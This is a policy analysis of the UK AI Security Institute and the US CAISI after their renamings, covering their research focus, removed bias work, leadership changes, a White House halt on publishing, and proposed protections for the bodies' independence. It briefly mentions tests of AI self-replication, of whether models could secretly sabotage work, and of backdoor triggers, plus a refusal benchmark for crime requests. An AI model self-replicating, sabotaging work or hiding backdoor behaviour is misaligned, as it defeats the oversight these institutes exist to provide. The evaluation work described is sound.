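AISI's work after its renaming does not look like a retreat to cybercrime, and its model tests changed too. Its late-2024 reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 covered biology, hacking, software and safeguards, so they mostly examined what a model could do. In November 2025 it described alignment tests of three Anthropic models, including a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. It had also built a test of whether a model could copy itself across the internet. It reported that success rates on its self-replication tasks rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, although it had no evidence of a model trying this unprompted.

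### Crime, society and the missing work on bias

The criminal misuse team was the most visible addition in February 2025, when Kyle told Onwurah that he had launched it, but it was slow to form. In July the institute was still advertising for a criminal misuse workstream lead, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push* (2025). The AI Security Institute's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?*, which set out the team's approach, included a similar appeal for staff.

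In its early test, the team wrote requests for help with crimes, such as how to embezzle from an employer without the auditors noticing, and reworded them to make a large set. It gave these to several models, and another AI model marked each response as a refusal, an unsubstantial answer or a substantial one. The results show developers where their models answer requests they should refuse. The institute acknowledged that the test covered only text and single exchanges. The test also didn't measure whether an answer would help a criminal more than an internet search would, which the team planned to study separately with human participants.

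The criminal misuse team published two posts in a year, a modest result for a team that ministers put at the centre of the announcement. The first, in December 2025, described work with other experts against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The other, early in 2026, set out a framework for measuring how AI helps with fraud and cybercrime. The AI Security Institute's *About* page later included alignment and control among its examples of the institute's research areas, but not criminal misuse. Chemistry and biology are also missing from the list, so the omission doesn't mean that the team had closed.

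The institute continued its research on society but replaced the heading "societal impacts" with two new ones, Human Influence and Societal Resilience. Human Influence studies manipulation and emotional attachment to chatbots. Societal Resilience, which the agenda described as a new activity for 2025, covers dangers such as overreliance on AI, disruption to jobs, and markets destabilised by many AI agents acting at once. In the following year, the institute published a large study of how voters use chatbots for political information, and its persuasion experiments appeared in *Science*. It also ran a pilot study of workers' productivity with the government's Future of Work Unit. Its December 2025 trends report found that more than a third of people in Britain had used AI for emotional support or social contact.

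One grant programme continued through the renaming. In October 2024 the institute invited applications for grants on "systemic" safety, meaning the effects of AI on the institutions and services people depend on, and it announced 20 awards in April 2025. Kyle evidently did not want to cancel work on AI's effects on society as a whole.

The social research did become narrower, because the research agenda has no strand on bias, which means that a system treats some groups worse than others. Overreliance and persuasion, which the agenda does cover, can affect anybody. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told The Independent that he was "deeply concerned" about the removal of bias from the remit, and he doubted that the government had a plan to deal with it elsewhere. The agenda has no strand on privacy either, though ministers never announced that they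 were dropping it.

The record of work is less damning, because none of the institute's posts in the year before the renaming was mainly about bias. Staff may have tested for it within larger exercises, and an early account of the institute's methods, which included some demonstrations, came out five days before that year began. This evidence suggests that Kyle mainly withdrew a promise of future work, rather than closing an existing programme. The withdrawal still mattered, because campaigners had been able to ask ministers when the promised work would appear, until Kyle made clear that it was no longer planned.

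Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, told The Independent that if the government stopped asking what data companies use to train models, it would leave decisions about that data to the most powerful internet platforms. In practice, the companies already made those decisions. The institute's founding remit had included possible tools for checking training data for bias, but keeping the old name wouldn't have given its researchers access to the data.

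### The objection to defence work

The AI Now Institute, an American research group, objected to the changes that came with the renaming. Its chief AI scientist, Khlaaf (2025), interpreted the partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory as a turn towards the use of frontier AI by the armed forces and intelligence agencies. She argued that these models are themselves a security risk, because hackers can exploit their weaknesses and an adversary may be able to extract sensitive training data. She feared that superficial checks done in the name of security would clear the models for military use too early, and she wanted evaluators who were insulated from partnerships with industry.

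The published work gives little support to the first part of her objection. None of the 33 posts in the following year is about military uses of AI, though this is weak reassurance because any tests of a military system would almost certainly be secret. The connection with defence was not new, since the government had said in 2023 that the institute would draw on defence and national security expertise. In his letter, Kyle said the laboratory's role was to help assess scientific abilities that have both peaceful and harmful uses, which sounds closer to the institute's existing work on weapons than to approving AI for soldiers.

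Khlaaf's point about industry was better supported. The government announced its memorandum with Anthropic in the same press release as the renaming, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supplied a quotation for it. A company whose models the institute tests was therefore helping to launch its new name. But the renaming did not make the institute any more or less dependent on the companies.

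Another critic thought the institute still focused too much on danger. In *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025), Ayesha Bhatti of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, complained that the government was "doubling down" on narrow risks. She wanted an "AI Solutions Institute" that would spread good practice in using the technology. This was an older idea, since the original taskforce had also had the job of helping the country adopt AI. Her description of the institute as narrow fits Kyle's press release better than it fits the institute's work that year, which included research on voters, workers and the mathematics of making AI honest.

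### What Lutnick changed

From the start, the American institute's goals combined caution with promotion of AI. NIST said the institute would advance the science of AI safety and develop tests and guidelines to help "accelerate the safe development of AI". Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* reports that the institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, described similar goals in March 2024, with an emphasis on reducing the risks of models, working with allies, and watermarking. Watermarking marks AI-made content so that people can recognise it.

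The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* uses the word "safety" only in the institute's old name. Lutnick kept the voluntary agreements, the guidance for developers and the testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks. He also kept the renamed centre inside NIST, as Burkhardt (2025) confirmed to the agency's advisers a week later in *NIST Announcements*. But he made the centre industry's main contact in government, told it to resist foreign regulation of American technology, and wanted it to help secure "US dominance" of international AI standards.

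Lutnick presented the change as freeing innovators, who would "no longer be limited by these standards". He said people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" for "far too long". The criticism was odd because the institute had no power to limit anyone.

Lutnick said the centre would concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Loss of control is hard to demonstrate before it happens, so a cautious official could take the phrase as a reason not to work on it. Lutnick did ask for tests of hidden behaviour, but only in "adversaries' AI systems". These tests would cover backdoors, which are secret instructions that make a model misbehave when it meets a particular trigger. Alignment researchers worry about hidden behaviour in any model, because training can produce it unintentionally.

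Two American interpretations of the change appeared within about a month. Paulo Carvao of the Harvard Kennedy School saw the extra letter in CAISI as "a mark of a deeper change in national priorities", from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and competition (Carvao, 2025). Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that lobbies on AI policy, saw "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name", pointing to the centre's role in evaluating models and finding vulnerabilities in domestic and foreign systems. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, also quotes him calling on lawmakers to give the centre enough resources and authority. Seeking that support gave him a reason to stress continuity, since Republicans in Congress were more likely to fund a body they regarded as part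 of Trump's programme than a leftover from Biden's.

### The American work before and after

Carson was right that the testing continued. In the year before the renaming, the US centre examined Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before release, and published guidance on misuse and work on agent hijacking. In the year after, it found serious flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, tested Anthropic's filters and signed agreements with three more companies. Paul Christiano remained head of safety until 2026, even though the administration had removed "safety" from the centre's name.

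Carvao was right about public accountability. After the renaming, the centre published evaluations only of Chinese models, beginning with DeepSeek's, and the public learned about the flaws in ChatGPT Agent from OpenAI.

Joint work with Britain followed the same pattern. The UK institute's blog lists no joint test of a named model between the report on o1 in December 2024 and the assessment of Kimi K3 in July 2026. The two bodies cooperated in other ways in that time, but they had stopped publishing joint reports on unreleased American models, which were among the most useful things either had published for outsiders.

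The American centre had little alignment research to cut when it was renamed. Its best-known publications from the year before are model tests and guidance for developers, and Lutnick's text gave it no reason to start work on alignment.

Work on society was more clearly cut, at least from the centre's stated duties. Kelly's vision had included watermarking, but Lutnick's list does not mention watermarking, discrimination or the effects of AI on the public. However, the list only stated duties, and a centre this small would have struggled to do much on these subjects under either name.

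### How much was due to the names

Labour took office in July 2024, seven months before Britain's institute was renamed, and the institute spent the rest of that year talking about safety and preparing for a statutory footing. The change of government therefore can't fully explain the new name. The government's priorities had also shifted over the winter. It launched a plan for AI and economic growth in January, and in the week of the renaming it joined the United States in refusing to sign a declaration at the Paris AI summit.

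Kyle gave his own reasons for the change. He expected stronger protection against AI's dangers to raise public confidence and so encourage people to use AI. He also told Onwurah that the change met "public expectations of an organisation like the Institute", though he cited no evidence of what the public expected. His best reason was that the AI abilities most relevant to national security had, he wrote, shown a "clear upward trend" over the previous 18 months.

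That trend also explains much of the growth in control research. In late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 5% of the institute's software tasks that would take a person an hour or more. By mid-2025 they completed over 40%. Researchers learn little from asking whether a model could secretly sabotage an hour of work if it can't do the work. Once agents could do such work, companies began to use them on their own code, and the question became urgent regardless of the institute's name.

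The institute was also growing. The AI Safety Institute had 23 technical researchers in February 2024 and, according to the AI Security Institute, more than 30 that May. By June 2026 there were more than 100. A larger staff could easily explain ten extra blog posts, but not why the share about alignment and control rose from 9% to 24%. The new staff did not greatly speed up model testing either. The institute evaluated 16 models in its first year and had passed 30 by December 2025, roughly the same pace. The extra effort seems to have gone into research, as promised in the March 2025 hiring notice.

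That leaves only two changes that clearly began with the British announcement: the removal of bias from the remit and the creation of the criminal misuse team. In *Our 2025 year in review*, the institute's next director, Beaumont (2025), described a shift to a "clearer, more focused remit", which is hard to reconcile with Kyle's assurance that the work wouldn't change. But Beaumont's list of the year's achievements also included deeper alignment tests and the persuasion experiments. The word "safety" remained in use elsewhere. In 2026 the institute deepened its partnership with Australia's AI Safety Institute and issued a joint statement with Germany on "advanced AI safety and security".

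In the United States the effects are harder to separate, because Lutnick changed the centre's name and mission in a single statement, five months into a new administration. The centre's budget had barely changed, so money was not the cause. Progress in AI explains part of the attention to China, because by 2025 Chinese companies were publishing the weights of very capable models, which were important to test. A Democratic administration might well have tested DeepSeek too.

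The new administration directed the American testing centre to fight foreign regulation and seek dominance over international standards. No advance in AI required these duties, and they would have changed the centre's relationship with the companies even if Lutnick had kept the old name.

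## Political control of the institutes

Lutnick could rewrite the US centre's mission in a press statement because no statute protects it. In 2026 the White House apparently used the same weakness to intervene in who led the centre, what it published and whom its staff answered to. Much of this account comes from anonymous officials, so the table separates their claims from what the government has confirmed or documents show.

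| 2026 | On the record | From unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| April | Commerce chose Chris Fall as director instead of Collin Burns | The White House forced Burns out after four days because he had worked at Anthropic |
| April | None | Lutnick invited two White House officials to co-manage the centre |
| June | A senator asked the White House about reports of a halt in publication | White House officials ordered the halt |
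| July | Fall resigned, and the director of NIST became acting head | None |
| September and October | Trump replaced the term "artificial intelligence" across government, and the centre's name changed | None |
| October | Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force | The White House planned to take in three of the centre's senior officials |
| November | The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre | Someone in government asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office |

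Reporters usually know who their unnamed sources are and try to check the story with other people, but readers can't weigh the sources' motives. Some of these sources were on opposite sides of a dispute between the Commerce Department and the White House.

### Two directors in three months

Burns had been a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic before the Commerce Department picked him to run the centre. He started on a Monday in April and the White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to Slashdot's summary of a Washington Post report, *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). The newspaper's unnamed sources said officials were worried about his time at Anthropic. In February the Pentagon had already effectively blacklisted the company for refusing to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI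 leader out in a year*.

The Commerce Department gave a different account. According to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026), the department selected Fall while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to go in a different direction. This account does not explain why the department changed its mind. The Wall Street Journal also reported that the White House had asked Burns to resign, and that some officials attributed this to the feud with Anthropic. White House involvement therefore seems likely, though the motive is less certain.

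It was reasonable to object to Burns because he would have overseen tests of models made by his former employers and their rivals. Officials usually deal with such conflicts by selling shares and staying out of certain decisions. The reported complaint was only about his ties to the company that was in a dispute with the president, although a general objection to company ties would also have covered his work at OpenAI. If the reports are right, the centre lost a specialist in frontier models for a reason unrelated to his skill.

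Fall knew government much better. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and had spent more than seven years at the Office of Naval Research, according to Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?*. He had a doctorate in neuroscience and had spent most of his career managing public research. He lasted about three months. Commerce spokesperson Benno Kass confirmed his resignation on 20 July to Axios (*Scoop*, 2026).

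The administration gave no reason for Fall's departure (NDTV, *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*). Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, later suggested in a letter (Khanna, 2026) that the White House had forced Fall out too. But the letter also says that Fall resigned, which remains the only official account.

Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, took over as acting head while also directing NIST, the centre's parent agency. Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, wrote that the centre lacked a permanent leader at a delicate moment for federal technology policy. In August Khanna cited reporting that a nomination was still several weeks away. The post was still vacant in November.

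### Reports that stopped, and some that did not

President Trump's order of 2 June gave the National Security Agency the power to decide which models need special attention. The following week, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, reportedly told the centre to stop publishing model assessments while agencies implemented the order. The Wall Street Journal report appears in Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. White House officials also reportedly told the centre to take down its May announcement of agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

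White House spokeswoman Liz Huston replied that carrying out Trump's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort" and that Cairncross was doing excellent work. Her published comments neither confirmed nor denied the instruction. The Journal's sources said some officials resented Cairncross's growing influence and thought the June order had given a new group work that the centre was already doing, which gave those officials a reason to talk to a reporter.

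White House documents give some support to their view that the centre was losing influence. A national security memo published the same week as the order named security officials in its section on AI threats and left out the centre. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme for coordinating reports of software vulnerabilities across government, and listed the Commerce Department as a participant but not the centre.

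The halt was not complete, at least at first. CAISI (2026) finished its assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on 8 July and published the main findings. It judged the model probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. Later that month, UK AISI and CAISI published their joint report on hacking, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The Associated Press wrote in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research, but it stopped later than the reported order.

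Both July reports were about Chinese models. Officials may have relaxed the halt, made exceptions or applied it only to American products. Any of these would distort outsiders' picture, because they would read about the weaknesses of Chinese models and nothing about their American competitors. But Cairncross can't have created that imbalance, because the centre had published evaluations only of Chinese models for the previous year.

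The administration's AI Action Plan told the centre to study whether Chinese models repeated Communist Party talking points or censored answers, and to publish the results "as appropriate". Khanna cited press reports that the centre's latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer covered this. General caution about publishing, or a shortage of staff to do the tests, would explain the gap better than a wish to protect American companies, because such findings would embarrass China and help those companies.

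### What Congress could find out

Members of Congress began asking about the missing reports by 26 June, earlier than the August date given by the Associated Press. On that day Ted Budd, a senator from North Carolina and a Republican like the president, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the White House science director. He wrote about reports that someone had directed the centre to stop publishing its findings on frontier models (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026).

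Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick on 13 August. He asked for the specific justification for the changes of director, the deleted announcement and the blocked reports. He also asked whether the centre would test future Chinese models for propaganda, and set a deadline of 1 September.

Lutnick's department had a poor record of answering such letters. In October, Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, complained that it had not formally replied to any of her oversight requests in nearly two years. She gave it until 6 November to respond, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026). Her complaint concerned the department's general conduct, but it helps explain why a letter from a member of the minority party achieves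 so little. The minority can ask for documents but usually can't issue a subpoena, a legal order to produce them.

That will change in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses. They appear eager to investigate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), but their list is already long and includes AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents and the Commerce Department's decisions on selling Nvidia chips to China. A centre with at most a few dozen specialists could easily be overlooked. But the June halt would take little work to investigate, since a committee would need to find out who gave the instruction, when, and which finished reports it affected.

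Congress may also take more interest in the centre's work. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to assess the causes of AI incidents quickly and advise colleagues. It intends to rely on its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies. If the centre can't publish, the caucus will get much of its information from those contacts, many of whom will work for the companies involved.

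### A new name and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the order as ushering in "super intelligence", a term researchers usually keep for a hypothetical system far more capable than people at almost everything. Trump uses it for the whole technology. By the next day NIST had retitled its general page on AI *Super intelligence* (2017), and by 12 October the centre was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Lutnick's 2025 renaming had come with new duties, but this one seems to have been part of a change of vocabulary across government.

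The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, matters more to the centre than the name does. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* lists four leaders, each of whom already has another government job:

- Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who is in charge
- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer
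- Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management

They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Their task is to coordinate federal efforts to keep America ahead in AI. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, the force will also handle the government's dealings with consumers, religious organisations, public interest groups, infrastructure providers and AI companies.

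These are jobs for a coordinating committee, which would still need someone else to test models. The centre has the experience to do that, but none of the four leaders comes from its parent department. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, so the NSA's judgement of a model can reach the force more directly than the centre's. In November, the White House told the Associated Press that Trump had asked his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology for a report on AI risks, but it did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre.

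Toh, of the Brennan Center, based his complaint about secrecy partly on the choice of Clayton and Michael. The choice of Ferguson partly weakens that argument, because the Federal Trade Commission enforces consumer protection law. He might raise privacy violations and fraud in the group, though someone would still have to test models for those harms.

### Closer to the White House

On 12 October the news site The Information reported a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. The report did not name the officials. It also said that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the centre six months earlier, which would have been in April, the month Burns was removed. According to a Reuters summary carried by CNA, the White House and the Commerce Department could not immediately be reached for comment.

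A senior Commerce official gave the account of the invitation, in which Commerce Secretary Lutnick shared control willingly. A White House official instead blamed problems coordinating with Commerce, which made the change sound necessary. Each account suits the official who gave it, but in both, authority over the centre was passing to Kratsios and Cairncross. If the April invitation is real, Cairncross may have halted publication in June as one of the centre's managers, with Lutnick's consent.

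On 8 November, the Associated Press cited two former government officials who said that officials at the centre had recently been "asked to informally report" to a White House office, which the article does not identify. This arrangement could be the October plan in progress or a looser substitute for it. The sources wanted anonymity to protect current staff from repercussions, which suggests that people inside the centre were nervous.

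Formally transferring three officials would create new job titles and a chain of command that Congress could examine. Under an informal arrangement, Raman remains responsible on paper for work that somebody else directs, and a committee that summoned him might learn very little. By early December, it appears that no one had publicly confirmed the move or nominated a permanent director.

### Influence or silence

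Supporters of the move argue that it could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. A small unit inside a standards agency is easy to overlook, as the June security memo showed. Officials who work beside the president's advisers can warn them about a model before they make a decision, and advisers who rely on a unit may defend its budget.

The export controls that the Commerce Department imposed on Anthropic's models in June show what such influence could look like. Politico reported that Fall was behind the talks with Anthropic's executives about restoring access. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* reports Anthropic's statement that the centre's researchers had tested its safeguards. The centre has no power to give companies orders, but its staff were helping a department that has it. The government lifted the controls within three weeks, though it is not known how much the tests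 affected that decision.

Critics expect political supervisors to mute or alter unwelcome findings. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, an American science policy group, told the Associated Press that she hoped such institutions would have nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. Some critics suspect officials would soften results out of deference to the technology industry. In June, however, the pressure came from security officials, who were restricting the centre. OpenAI was urging the administration to preserve the centre's power, and OpenAI's Chris Lehane told reporters that the centre was capable of sophisticated testing.

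OpenAI had its own reasons to prefer a civilian centre that relies on voluntary agreements, which is less strict with companies. Analysts told the Wall Street Journal that companies might have to change their release plans if national security officials could judge a model risky and slow its deployment. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI adviser, warned that overzealous testing by any agency could hold back innovation. The centre could lose its independence to security officials who want secrecy, or to advisers who want less testing, even if no company asked for special treatment.

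So far, the drawbacks of closeness to political leaders are easier to see than the benefits. Since April the centre has lost two directors and much of its public output. By November it had not received the larger budget that the administration requested. The centre could have gained influence in private without leaving a public trace, but that lack of a trace is also a drawback, because voters can't tell whether ministers or presidents ignored good advice or never received any.

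### The UK institute inside its ministry

The UK institute is formally no more independent. It belonged to DSIT until July 2026, when it moved to the Cabinet Office. It has never had a statute of its own setting out who appoints its director, how long the director serves or who has the final say over a report. Its staff are civil servants, who normally keep their jobs when the government changes but take direction from ministers. In 2025 Kyle, then the minister in charge of DSIT, used that authority to drop bias from the institute's remit. Ministers also speak for the institute in Parliament, where they declined to say which companies had supplied models.

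In practice its leadership has been much steadier. There is no public sign that a minister removed either former director over politics or a previous employer. The institute has also kept a chief technology officer who used to work at OpenAI, while a similar background at Anthropic reportedly made Burns unacceptable in Washington.

The British case also suggests that a technical body can be close to power without being silenced. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argues that the UK institute has more influence across government than its American counterpart, partly because Leung also advises the Prime Minister. It points out that OpenAI's published account of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's account of Mythos and Fable each credit the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and the American centre with none. The American centre may have reported faults that the companies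 did not mention, but it has not publicly corrected the impression that it found none.

The UK institute has published findings that were awkward for OpenAI, Anthropic and itself. It withholds others, citing security and intellectual property. Nothing in its public record shows a minister blocking a result for political reasons. This is only mildly reassuring, because a successful block would leave little evidence, and without a statute the director would have no legal right to publish against a minister's wishes.

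Ministers can also influence a technical body by wanting alarming results. The Zero Energy findings helped Burnham's case when he called for a line in the sand. The institute openly described the test's limits, and there is no evidence that anybody changed the result to suit him. But warnings that please one Prime Minister may be unwelcome to the next, who would control the institute's budget and remit.

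### What would protect a technical body

A fixed term for the director, the most familiar safeguard, might not have kept either American director in the job. The Commerce Department maintained that Burns was still in the process of joining, so a term that began on his first official day might not have covered him. Fall resigned, which a fixed term can't prevent. A rule requiring the government to give Congress written reasons for removing a director or withdrawing an announced appointment would have been more useful in April. So would a deadline for filling the vacancy, since an acting head who also runs the parent agency has less time for the centre and may be easier to bypass.

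A duty to publish would deal more directly with what happened in June. The law could require a summary of each evaluation within perhaps 60 days of a model's release, with dangerous technical details going only to cleared members of a legislative committee. The UK institute already publishes the success rates and costs of simulated attacks without explaining how to carry them out. It also sometimes announces tests in advance. In July it said that it would test Kimi K3 in the same way as other open-weight models once the weights were public. Announcing a test is an easy way to protect against companies or politicians burying the result, because outsiders will know to ask about it.

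The Pentagon's weapons-testing office shows that a duty to publish does not ensure that reports stay public. The office must put its annual reports to Congress online, but in 2026 it removed them from public view, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). A defence official said foreign adversaries could use AI to build profiles of American vulnerabilities from the reports. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had earlier cut the office's staff by about 74% and its budget by nearly 80%. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross sent a letter demanding an explanation, but the letter could not itself restore the reports or the staff.

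A separate budget line, preferably covering several years, would help protect an institute's independence. If Congress or Parliament votes money specifically for testing, a minister can't quietly spend it on something else after a bad report. The institute can also more easily refuse companies' offers of free computing or staff. Legislators could still cut the money in the next budget, and the bills to give the US centre a legal basis would not by themselves guarantee the sums they authorise.

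Britain has a working model in the Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces the government's official economic forecasts. The Chancellor needs a Commons committee's consent to appoint or dismiss its chair, and the law requires the office to publish its forecasts even when they embarrass the Treasury. Parliament could give the UK institute similar protection without making it a regulator. But the office has a legal right to the government information it needs, while the institute depends on voluntary access to models. A company that expected an unflattering report within 60 days might decline to supply its next model, so the institute could lose some of its tests under a duty to publish unless Parliament also made access compulsory.
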